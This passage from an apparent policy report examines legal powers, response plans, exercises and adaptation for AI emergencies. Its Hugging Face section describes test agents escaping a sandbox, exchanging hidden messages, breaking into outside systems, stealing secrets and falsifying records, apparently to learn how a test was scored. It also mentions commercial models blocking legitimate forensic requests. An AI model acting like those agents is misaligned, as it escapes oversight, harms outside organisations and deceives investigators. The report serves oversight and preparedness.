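| Direct a company's actions | UK Civil Contingencies Act; new AI powers proposed in 2025 | British ministers | Under the existing Act, Parliament must approve within seven days | Reaches little beyond a company's British operations |
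| Restrict access to a model | EU AI Act | European Commission | The same court review | Does little about a model that only the company uses |
| Stop a computing workload | US Defense Production Act, read broadly | President | The president must make formal findings before controlling a civilian market | Untested, and officials may not know which machines to stop |
| Take over development | The same Act, read more broadly still | President | Congress and the courts | Lawyers dispute that the Act allows it |

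### Europe's powers and the research exemption

The European Commission has some of the clearest powers over companies that build frontier AI. Since August 2026, it has been able to investigate them, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It can also evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company as much for ignoring a demand for information, or answering it misleadingly, as for breaking the safety rules.

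The Commission is now trying out these powers on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

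The European Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. An investigation would open more than four months after OpenAI disclosed its break-in on 21 July. That pace is reasonable for deciding whether to fine a company, but far too slow for stopping an agent.

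The Commission might also lose. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that a company does before it puts a model on the market. Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubt the Act covers the two break-ins, because both happened during tests. People familiar with the planned investigations think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Act's wording offers support for both sides. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Including development would make little sense if all development were exempt. The Commission's description of these risks, quoted by Fortune (2026), includes loss of control and "cyber offense". The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI's agents ended up on Hugging Face's real systems, though OpenAI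 presumably never meant to test them there. A court would have to decide whether an accidental test in the real world counts.

The outcome may also depend on which models the agents were running, because the testing exemption covers a model only until the company puts it on the market.

A research exemption is useful because without one, a university might have to satisfy a regulator before running a harmless experiment. But if the companies' reading is right, the Commission may have to wait for a company to sell a model before acting, even if the model has already attacked somebody. Lawmakers could fix this fairly simply by ending the exemption for any test that affects computers outside the company, while keeping it for ordinary research.

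### Emergency powers in the UK

British ministers cannot rely on the EU's powers. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, concluded that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the think tank's proposals, under which a planned AI bill would let the government obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models during a crisis. Companies would also have to report serious incidents.

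The Centre wanted these powers to be part of a wider framework modelled on the UK's preparations for biological threats. Under this framework, leading AI companies would take part in regular tests of the response. At the time, the government had not announced what the AI bill would contain or when it would consult on it.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is a general law that lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare in the UK, such as loss of life or a failure of the power supply. Ministers must be satisfied that they need the regulations urgently and that existing law may not be enough. In principle, they could use the regulations to make a company suspend a service. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones.

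So the Centre's conclusion seems slightly too strong, but the old law would be awkward to use. Officials would have to draft orders about an unfamiliar technology during the crisis, and companies would probably dispute what the orders meant. The early signs of an AI emergency, such as a stolen model that nobody has used yet, might also not threaten "serious damage". New powers aimed at AI could cover such cases.

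These powers would need limits at least as strict as those in the 2004 Act, because a minister who can cut off a chatbot used by millions of people could also use that power against one that criticises the government. Without slowing the initial response, the law could make an order expire after a few days unless a judge extends it, and could require the government to publish its reasons once the danger has passed.

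British orders would also have limited effect abroad. If an American company runs its model in Texas, a British minister may be able to cut off British users but probably cannot stop the model.

### Stopping the computers

Many of the AI companies and the computers they use are in the United States, so its government has less trouble with jurisdiction than other governments do. Its main difficulty is finding a law that gives it the powers it needs.

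The best-known candidate among existing legal powers is the US Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense" and control how materials, services and facilities are distributed. President Biden relied on it in 2023 when he required developers to report on their largest models. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president could go much further and claim so much of the available computing power that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. The Act, read literally, seems to allow this, but its feasibility is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

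Congress wrote the Act mainly to help the government get things made, so the government would have to use it indirectly to stop something. For example, the president might order a cloud company to run an urgent government job on the machines running a dangerous model, which would displace the model. To control the general civilian market for a material, the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the market. Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it, so a plan that depends on it could fail if Congress does not vote in time.

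If an agent has broken into other people's computers, a warrant may work better. In 2021 the FBI, with a court's permission, removed hackers' back doors from hundreds of American computers without first asking the owners. A judge must approve such an operation, which is a good safeguard, and can do so within hours. But investigators need evidence of a crime, and a company that runs a reckless experiment on its own computers may not have committed one.

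Any of these orders has to name the right machines. No US agency can currently verify what is running on the most powerful AI chips, so officials would have to rely on the developer or the cloud company to tell them. A law requiring cloud companies to keep records of what is running on which machines, and to have a tested way of halting a customer's workload, might therefore do more good than a broader power to give orders.

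### China's emergency system

China has done more than the United States to fit AI into an existing emergency system. Since the early 2000s it has had a national framework that sets out responsibilities and helps officials move resources quickly. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, from prevention to reconstruction, much like those emergency managers use elsewhere.

In February 2025, China's new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that require "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

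In September 2025, a national standards committee added more detailed guidelines for companies that provide generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of model inputs and outputs. China also has a power over model releases that the US federal government lacks. Under rules from 2023, companies must register public-facing models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before offering them.

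Zhang and colleagues find, however, that these rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks as well. To pass the assessment, a company has to show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values" and does not discriminate. Rules for public services also don't cover models that a company uses only for its own research. China relies partly on voluntary safety commitments too, which 17 of its AI companies signed in December 2024. Five more signed an updated version in 2025.

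Putting AI on the national list gives Chinese officials a chain of command, which is a considerable advantage at the start of a crisis. But it won't help much if the officials at the top have no test results to base their decisions on.

### Taking over development

A government could run the development of AGI itself instead of only giving orders to AI companies. Harrigan's amendment would make the Pentagon study this option, including the project's chain of command, location, staffing and defences against spies.

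A president who took over an AI company without clear support from Congress might lose in court. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The government would also have to pay fair compensation for any property it took, which would be an enormous sum for companies this large.

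A government might not need to take over whole companies. Buying or commandeering the computers could have much the same effect, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out. But a project also needs researchers, whom the government can't commandeer.

Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would make a central project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether one is a good idea. The most important suggestion is a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to refuse new training runs. Both the project's leaders and its technical staff could start an emergency pause. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risks would not be evaluating their own work.

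Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of abilities, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) grew by a set factor. When Hastings-Woodhouse compared the companies' policies in 2025, OpenAI tested its models at every doubling of effective compute and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 64-fold, teams would report six times under a doubling rule but only twice under a sixfold rule.

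One argument for a central project is security. RAND found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights without government help. A single guarded site is easier to defend than several commercial ones, but a thief who got in would find everything there. Governments could get some of the same protection without a takeover by helping companies guard their own sites.

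The other argument is restraint, because a single project has no domestic rival to worry about. Suppose that five companies see the same warning sign, and that each independently has a 90% chance of stopping. The chance that all five stop is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

A single, equally cautious project would stop 90% of the time. These figures are invented, and real companies do not decide independently. A company that sees its rivals carry on may well do the same, which would strengthen the case for centralisation.

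The comparison changes if politicians put pressure on the project. A president who had promised to reach AGI before China might reduce the project's chance of stopping to 50%, and the five companies would then be the safer choice. In this example, centralisation helps only if the project's chance of stopping is above 59%. The board's independence therefore matters a great deal. An advisory board would be easy to ignore, and even a board with binding authority can fail if the president can replace its members.

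Pressure of this kind seems quite likely, since a government would probably start the project to win a race. Other countries might respond with their own projects, threats or sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the project's leaders to keep the option of giving up on building AGI quickly if it cannot be done safely, and to prepare for diplomacy with rivals. A treaty to slow development would need similar preparation. But it is hard to imagine the leaders of a project meant to reach AGI first recommending to Congress that diplomats outside the project take over.

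Concentrated power may be the most serious risk. Today a president who wanted to misuse frontier AI would have to win over or coerce several companies, whose staff can resign or talk to reporters. A central project would put the best models under one chain of command and behind secrecy laws. Hastings-Woodhouse says the project should have a detailed plan for crises, including "internal power grabs", as well as whistleblower protection and a formal channel for dissent. These safeguards would help, but the government they are meant to restrain would also run them.

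The project could lose talent too. Some researchers would refuse to work for the military, some would dislike the pay or the secrecy, and many foreign researchers might fail to get a security clearance. Harrigan's amendment includes measures for part of this problem, even though its programme would be much smaller. It would create a special route for hiring from AI companies, send staff back to those companies for at least 90 days at a time to keep their skills current, and require yearly reports on how government pay compares. If the researchers who left were the most worried about safety, centralisation would make the work more dangerous as well as slower.

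These problems make a takeover a poor emergency measure. It would take at least months, and many emergencies would be over by then. The case for studying it in advance is much stronger, because a president who is frightened enough by a model may try it anyway, and a project with a board and pause rules designed beforehand would be safer than an improvised one.

### OpenAI's proposal and the voluntary approach

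OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a far milder arrangement. It calls for a federal law requiring companies to assess severe risks, report incidents, protect model weights and hire outside auditors every year. CAISI would become a permanent institution with its own funding, and its director would report to a senior cabinet member. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release.

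CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI failed to finish by a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The deadline would give CAISI a strong reason to work quickly, but an underfunded CAISI would often miss it, and companies could then release models before the mandatory evaluation was complete.

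OpenAI also argues that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules for AI. That is in slight tension with leaving every release decision to the developer. One can defend combining the two, since a regulator with a veto might block useful models out of excessive caution, and publicity does put pressure on companies. But in an emergency, a government needs some way to overrule a developer that has read the findings and disagrees.

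Under OpenAI's proposal, independent assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine a company's internal use of its models, its security and its progress towards AI that improves itself, but the duty to report incidents applies to "deployed models". A company could argue that a model under test is not deployed, yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment about seven weeks after the company published the proposal. Congress could remove the doubt by making the duty cover any model that affects outside systems.

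The administration has so far preferred voluntary agreements with developers, such as the September accord. These have the same strengths and weaknesses here as they do for sharing information, but a refusal could do more damage in an emergency. A developer might decline to switch off its model because it is convinced the model is safe or is afraid of losing customers.

A government can keep the voluntary system for ordinary times and also pass a narrow emergency law, which might never affect companies that keep their promises. The law could let one named official order a developer or cloud company to halt a specific workload for 72 hours, and require a judge's approval for any longer halt.

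Congress may be more tempted to start by overriding state AI laws. OpenAI wants a federal framework to override state laws on the same risks, and Basumallik and colleagues thought the 2027 defence bill could include another attempt to override state AI laws. There is a reasonable case for replacing several state systems with one federal system. But if Congress overrode the state laws before creating a replacement, companies would no longer have to report to California's emergency office, and no federal office would have a legal right to the same reports.

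## Writing and rehearsing the response to an emergency

A legal power to halt a dangerous workload does little good if the official who holds it learns of the danger two weeks late, or doesn't know whom to phone at the data centre. A response plan settles these details beforehand by assigning each step, from the first alarm to the final investigation, to a particular person or office.

Governments that have a plan for cyberattacks can start from it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that the steps researchers have proposed for AI incidents closely match the standard steps for computer security incidents published by the US standards institute NIST. The table below breaks those steps into smaller ones and suggests who might take each.

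| Step | Who acts | What they need from the developer or cloud company | What tends to delay them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer's monitoring staff, or the victim | Alerts that reach a person at any hour | The alert looks like routine testing |
| Confirm | Specialists from the government's AI testing body | Records of what the system did, and someone who can explain them | The company is still investigating |
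| Classify | The lead body | How many copies are running, where, and what they can reach | Nobody has agreed on the levels |
| Notify | The lead body | A list of affected systems and their owners | Fear of publicity or of being wrong |
| Contain | The developer, then the cloud company, under orders if necessary | A tested way to halt one workload | Doubts about legal authority, and harm to other customers |
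| Restore | The owners of the affected systems, once a named official approves | Evidence that no copies or stolen passwords remain in use | Hidden copies |
| Investigate | Investigators independent of the company | Complete records, stored safely | Redactions and lawsuits |

### Where ordinary cyber plans fall short

When an AI agent escapes, the best evidence is on its developer's computers, including the reasoning that the agent wrote down as it worked. A hospital hacked by criminals also holds much of the evidence, and it usually wants help. An AI developer may face fines or lawsuits over the incident, so its lawyers have a reason to check everything before the company shares it.

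An AI agent can do a great deal before a committee meets. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. It would help if one official could order a short halt alone.

Shutting down an AI agent is also harder than shutting down infected servers. A firm that unplugs its own servers mostly harms itself, but halting an agent in a shared data centre can cut off other customers as well. Officials need to know beforehand who those customers are.

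### Noticing the problem and confirming it

A government will probably learn of an escaped agent from the agent's developer or victim, if at all. In the July 2025 RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that early warning depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. They also found no consensus on which warning signs matter most.

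The victim may be able to tell that an AI system attacked it but not whose system it was or whether it is still running. The quickest way to find out is probably for the lead body to phone a duty officer at every leading developer and cloud company, describe the attack, and ask each company to search its records within a few hours. This wouldn't find an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

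In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien propose something more permanent: an exchange through which the major developers and cloud companies would detect and disrupt hostile agents together. They also want agents that deal with critical infrastructure to carry lasting identifiers so investigators can trace them.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and confirmation out of the framework, arguing that a response should still work when both go badly. That seems right for small measures, such as pausing one test. It is much less convincing for the largest measures, because Gruetzemacher would require extremely high confidence before anyone shut down a power grid and concedes that such confidence may not come quickly.

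### Judging severity and telling people

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should start an emergency response. One difficulty is that people define "loss of control" differently. Somani and colleagues use it for failures of human oversight that lead to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Gruetzemacher counts only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A plan triggered by "a loss of control" might therefore start several times a month or never, depending on the definition used.

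Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers a way round this. Its researchers reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios, and compared them by how much harm they did and how hard it was to interrupt. They ended up with three degrees:

- Deviation does some harm but falls short of what US agencies count as a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can stop it only with difficulty.
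- Strict loss of control ends in human extinction.

A duty officer has little use for the last category. But in the first hour an official can ask the two underlying questions, which are how many people the incident could hurt and how hard it will be to stop. The official can then match the answers to thresholds agreed in advance.

The lead body also has to decide whom to tell before it knows much. It could send two messages. The first would go within an hour or so to the likely targets and the other developers, and would say only what to look for. The second, for the public, could wait until specialists had confirmed the cause. (Warning other countries is harder, because few channels exist for it.)

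### Containing the system

Gruetzemacher's main proposal is to treat accidents and adversaries differently. In an accident, AI systems get out of control because they interact too quickly or people depend on them too heavily. The remedy is a circuit-breaker, an automatic cut-off that people can reset quickly, like the rule that halts share trading when prices plunge. An adversary is an AI system that deliberately resists human control and will adapt to people's countermeasures. Governments would respond to it with progressively harsher measures, keeping each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

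The measures fall into three classes. Gruetzemacher writes that moving to each higher class should require a decision by someone more senior, and the last column shows what that might mean.

| Class | Against an adversary | After an accident | Who might decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch more closely and isolate particular systems | Automatic cut-offs and checkpoints where a person must approve | The developer |
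| 1 | Cut off networks and computers, together with other countries | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators | The lead body or a minister |
| 2 | Shut down critical infrastructure such as power, accepting catastrophic harm | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | The head of government |

Class 2 could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control permanently, and thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable because a false alarm would itself be a disaster.

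Somani and colleagues at RAND pay more attention to the company. They want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures, set rules for passing warnings upwards, and hold regular drills. They ask governments for shared definitions, better tracking of computing power, and possibly compulsory reporting. According to Gruetzemacher's summary, a second RAND report from 2025, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concentrates on the institutions and rules that must exist before anyone can respond.

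The RAND recommendations are for incidents that the developer can still stop, and Gruetzemacher's are for those it no longer can. A government with limited time should start with incidents the developer can still stop, since they are more likely and the preparations are cheap. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty, but that harsher measures need national-security authorisation.

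### Restoring service

Gruetzemacher adds a step, threat neutralisation, between containing a system and returning to normal, because the danger can remain even after containment succeeds. An adversarial system might have left dormant copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, and these could restart the emergency if officials lift the restrictions too soon.

Gruetzemacher suggests bringing data centres back in a restricted "safe mode" while specialists look for remaining threats. Somebody also has to approve the return to normal, and it should not be the person losing the most money from the shutdown, nor someone who would be blamed for any relapse but get no credit for reopening.

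### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, tested nearly all of these steps. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that should have had no direct internet access. Some agents looked for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet, concluded that Hugging Face might hold something useful, and broke in.

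Warnings had been appearing for weeks, according to OpenAI's technical report. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes on an internal service, and a team at the company noticed some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the internal service, and the next day responders found that agents had taken control of it. They closed the weaknesses they had found and let testing resume on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

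This is close to the mistake Gruetzemacher warns about. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests before the leaders responsible for incident response understood why the agents' messages to one another mattered.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it with the help of AI, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The company had also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

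On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI to stop the tests. Stopping them took about five and a half hours, during which agents read 956 of OpenAI's passwords, keys and other secrets. On 20 July, the two companies compared stolen passwords and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. This was nine days after the attack began, and a roll call of developers on 16 July might have shortened the delay.

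27 June, 4 July, 11 July and 19 July all fell on weekends. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. They switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A government could avoid this delay by arranging in advance for approved responders to use models without those blocks.

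### What governments did

No government is publicly known to have helped contain the break-in. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED does not report when OpenAI contacted them or what it told them.

No federal law required a report of the break-in, which Covino and colleagues think probably fell below the thresholds in state laws. KQED reports that California's law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Even if that law had applied, it would have given OpenAI 15 days to report from the day it linked its agents to the attack. The deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public.

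The next table compares the July response with the steps of the plan.

| Step | What happened | Was it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitoring tools at both companies raised alarms | Existed, but OpenAI kept testing after the June alarm |
| Confirm | The companies compared stolen passwords | Improvised |
| Classify | Staff on call made the decision in June | Improvised; OpenAI began writing severity levels for such behaviour afterwards |
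| Notify | Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public; OpenAI told the public and other affected services | Partly existed, as normal practice after a hack |
| Contain | Hugging Face rebuilt its machines; OpenAI stopped the tests and, by 25 July, all use of the main model | Partly existed; OpenAI widened its measures over several days |
| Restore | OpenAI allowed work to resume case by case, under new restrictions | Improvised after the failed restart on 7 July |
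| Investigate | OpenAI invited outside researchers; California later issued a subpoena | The invitation was improvised; the subpoena power existed |

OpenAI has since promised to specify who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify the people affected, and approve a restart. Governments could reasonably ask every leading developer for the same list, including phone numbers.

### What the investigators found

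Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The rest came mostly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

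The findings also make Gruetzemacher's distinction between accidents and adversaries less clear. Nobody designed the agents to work together, as in an accident, but they got around controls and researched how to falsify their own records, as an adversary would. Officials probably couldn't have determined which it was in the first hour, so it makes more sense to halt the workload either way and classify the incident later.

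Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the records that METR checked, though only on a small scale. Investigators therefore need a copy of the records that the agents cannot reach. They should also treat early reports as provisional. OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents were seeking the test's solutions, then reported a week later that they had also got into four accounts on other services.

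METR's investigation was valuable but narrow. OpenAI set its scope and could redact anything that was not public, though METR says its report points out every redaction important to its conclusions. The scope excluded the earlier warnings, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. METR therefore could not tell the public why staff let the test continue on 27 June, which a government writing a response plan would most want to know. METR also acknowledged that, while drafting and editing, it was aware that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

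### California's lawsuit

State governments have tried to get answers by legal means. Fifteen states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September, and sued on 16 November.

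The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

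California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company responded to subpoenas with material that included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. A court has yet to rule on the allegations.

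The two sides disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, the company learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control, whereas OpenAI says its own alarm alerted it on 19 July. OpenAI's timeline supports part of each account, since the alarm led the company to stop the tests, but it connected them to the attack only through its exchange with Hugging Face.

The money at stake may be small. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, although it could count violations quite differently. California also wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, and those would matter far more than the money.

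A lawsuit can punish a company and force it to release documents, but this one started four months after the attack and gives OpenAI good reason to be careful about what it volunteers. US aviation law partly solves this problem by keeping official investigators' reports on air crashes out of lawsuits for damages, which separates finding the cause from deciding who pays. A similar rule for AI might get responders the facts sooner. It would need limits, since a company should not be able to make evidence of recklessness unusable simply by handing it over.

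### What exercises have found

In RAND's Day After AGI games, participants rehearse advising the president in an emergency. *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one game. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the participants discuss options and recommend a course of action.

In the first turn, participants learn from US intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

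The participants had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be much better at judging them. They also wanted an agreed way of working with the company. Their advice depended on what they thought AGI was and how much time they had. Those who expected the first country to reach AGI to gain a lasting lead favoured aggressive measures that would bypass normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

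So people with the same briefing reached nearly opposite conclusions. A quick test of the company's model would have helped, though even a better briefing would not have removed all the disagreement, since some of it was about values. A company that asks for public money has a reason to exaggerate, so the plan should name who will check its claim before the president's advisers debate how to respond.

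The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held in Washington in April 2025. Participants played foreign governments and US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese AGI. They struggled to verify the intelligence and choose a proportionate response. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" and doubted that anyone could write one to cover every case.

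Huang is probably right about a complete manual, but much of what went wrong in July 2026 was basic. For example, nobody stopped a test, and two companies took days to connect their investigations, and a short plan could have helped with both problems.

AI companies also hold their own exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

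The planning Curi describes focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. This is understandable but mostly political, so a government shouldn't assume that the same companies have practised halting a workload at its request.

### Designing a useful exercise

An exercise is good at exposing missing contacts, facts and authority. If nobody in the room can name the law that lets them halt a workload, they have found a real gap. Participants learn much less about whether the response would work, because the organisers invented the AI system and decided how it would react.

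Repeating the game adds little evidence that a response would work. Even if the six RAND runs had been realistic, independent trials of a response and all six had succeeded, they could not have ruled out a high failure rate. A response that fails 39% of the time would still succeed six times in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05. A discussion around a table is much weaker evidence than a realistic trial.

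A government could get more from an exercise by building it like this:

- Begin early on a Saturday, with an ambiguous alert at one developer. Don't tell the players that it is an emergency.
- Invite the people who would really answer the phone at the lead body, the developer and the cloud company, and the lawyer who would approve an order.
- Leave the evidence with the company. Officials get it only if they ask the right person and that person agrees.
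- Have the agent do something new every 30 minutes, whether or not the players have decided anything.
- Make the players produce an actual order that names the law, the machines and the other customers affected.
- Have the cloud company halt a real but harmless workload, and time it.
- Make somebody decide when to restart, with a hidden copy of the agent still running.
- Record how long each step took, give every gap an owner and a deadline, and repeat the exercise within six months with different staff on duty.

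## Reducing the damage before it happens

A government can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, even if it can halt a workload within an hour. It can only limit the harm those people can do with the model, for example by fixing the software they might attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this societal adaptation, and defines it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability that has spread to a given extent.

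They want adaptation to complement controls on the models themselves, which they expect to work less well as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company advertised the same performance for a tenth of the price. Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards cheaply, and companies can't always keep the weights private. The weights of Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers.

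### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five stages. Somebody develops an AI ability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation acts on the last three stages. Against criminals who lock a hospital's files and demand money, it might include:

- Avoidance: making attacks harder to attempt or less profitable, for instance by tracing ransom payments and prosecuting the gangs.
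- Defence: making an attempt less likely to succeed, mainly by fixing the hospital's software.
- Remedy: limiting the damage from a successful attack, with backups and staff who can work on paper.

If criminals attempt N attacks a year, a share s of them succeed, and each success does damage D, the expected damage is N × s × D. With 40 attempts, a 10% success rate and $50 million of damage per success, that is $200 million a year. Halving all three numbers brings it down to $25 million. To do as well through defence alone, a government would have to cut the success rate from 10% to 1.25%. (The figures are invented, and real criminals adapt. A gang that finds hospitals well defended may attack schools instead.)

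### How long before a dangerous ability spreads

The most capable models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights and can cut off a customer. Open-weight models trail them, and this lag gives a government time to prepare. Planners can estimate the lag by picking a test close to the danger they worry about, such as taking over a practice network, and comparing the dates when a closed model and an open-weight model first passed it.

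Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that by 3 September companies were using two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, with "Mythos-like capabilities". If so, open-weight models lagged Mythos by less than five months. This estimate is loose because the essay gives no test scores, and a model could match Mythos at ordinary programming without matching it at hacking.

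If a five-month lag also applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced at the start of September, anyone could download a model with similar hacking skills from about February 2027.

A government gets more time to prepare if the company tells it about a new ability before releasing the model. For example, if a company gives two months' notice and open-weight models catch up five months after release, the government has seven months. The hospital figures below are invented. The encryption figures are measured from December 2026 to the end of each organisation's target period.

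| Task | Time needed | Compared with seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Update a hospital's ordinary computers | 2 months | 5 months to spare |
| Replace hospital scanners that can't take updates | 24 months | 17 months late |
| Replace encryption at OpenAI and Anthropic | About 7 months | Just in time |
| Replace encryption at Google | Up to 37 months | Up to 30 months late |
| Replace encryption across the US government | Up to 49 months | Up to 42 months late |

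When a task will finish late, officials need a stopgap. A hospital can disconnect an old scanner from the internet in a day or two, although its doctors may then have to carry images on a disk. An agency replacing its encryption can start with its most sensitive messages.

Planning for the shortest plausible lag is safer than planning for the average, because a government that finishes preparing early loses little. Theft would reduce the lag to almost nothing, since a thief who copied a model on the day it finished training would have it before the public did.

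### The main measures

The costs and times here are rough and will vary between countries.

| Measure | Main cost | Time to complete | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair software and infrastructure | Specialists and computing; far more where equipment needs replacing | Days for one fix, years for old equipment | Under way, with AI doing more of the work |
| Protect model weights from theft | Secure data centres, and slower work for researchers | Months for basic steps, years to withstand a determined state | Companies may not be able to stop such a state without government help |
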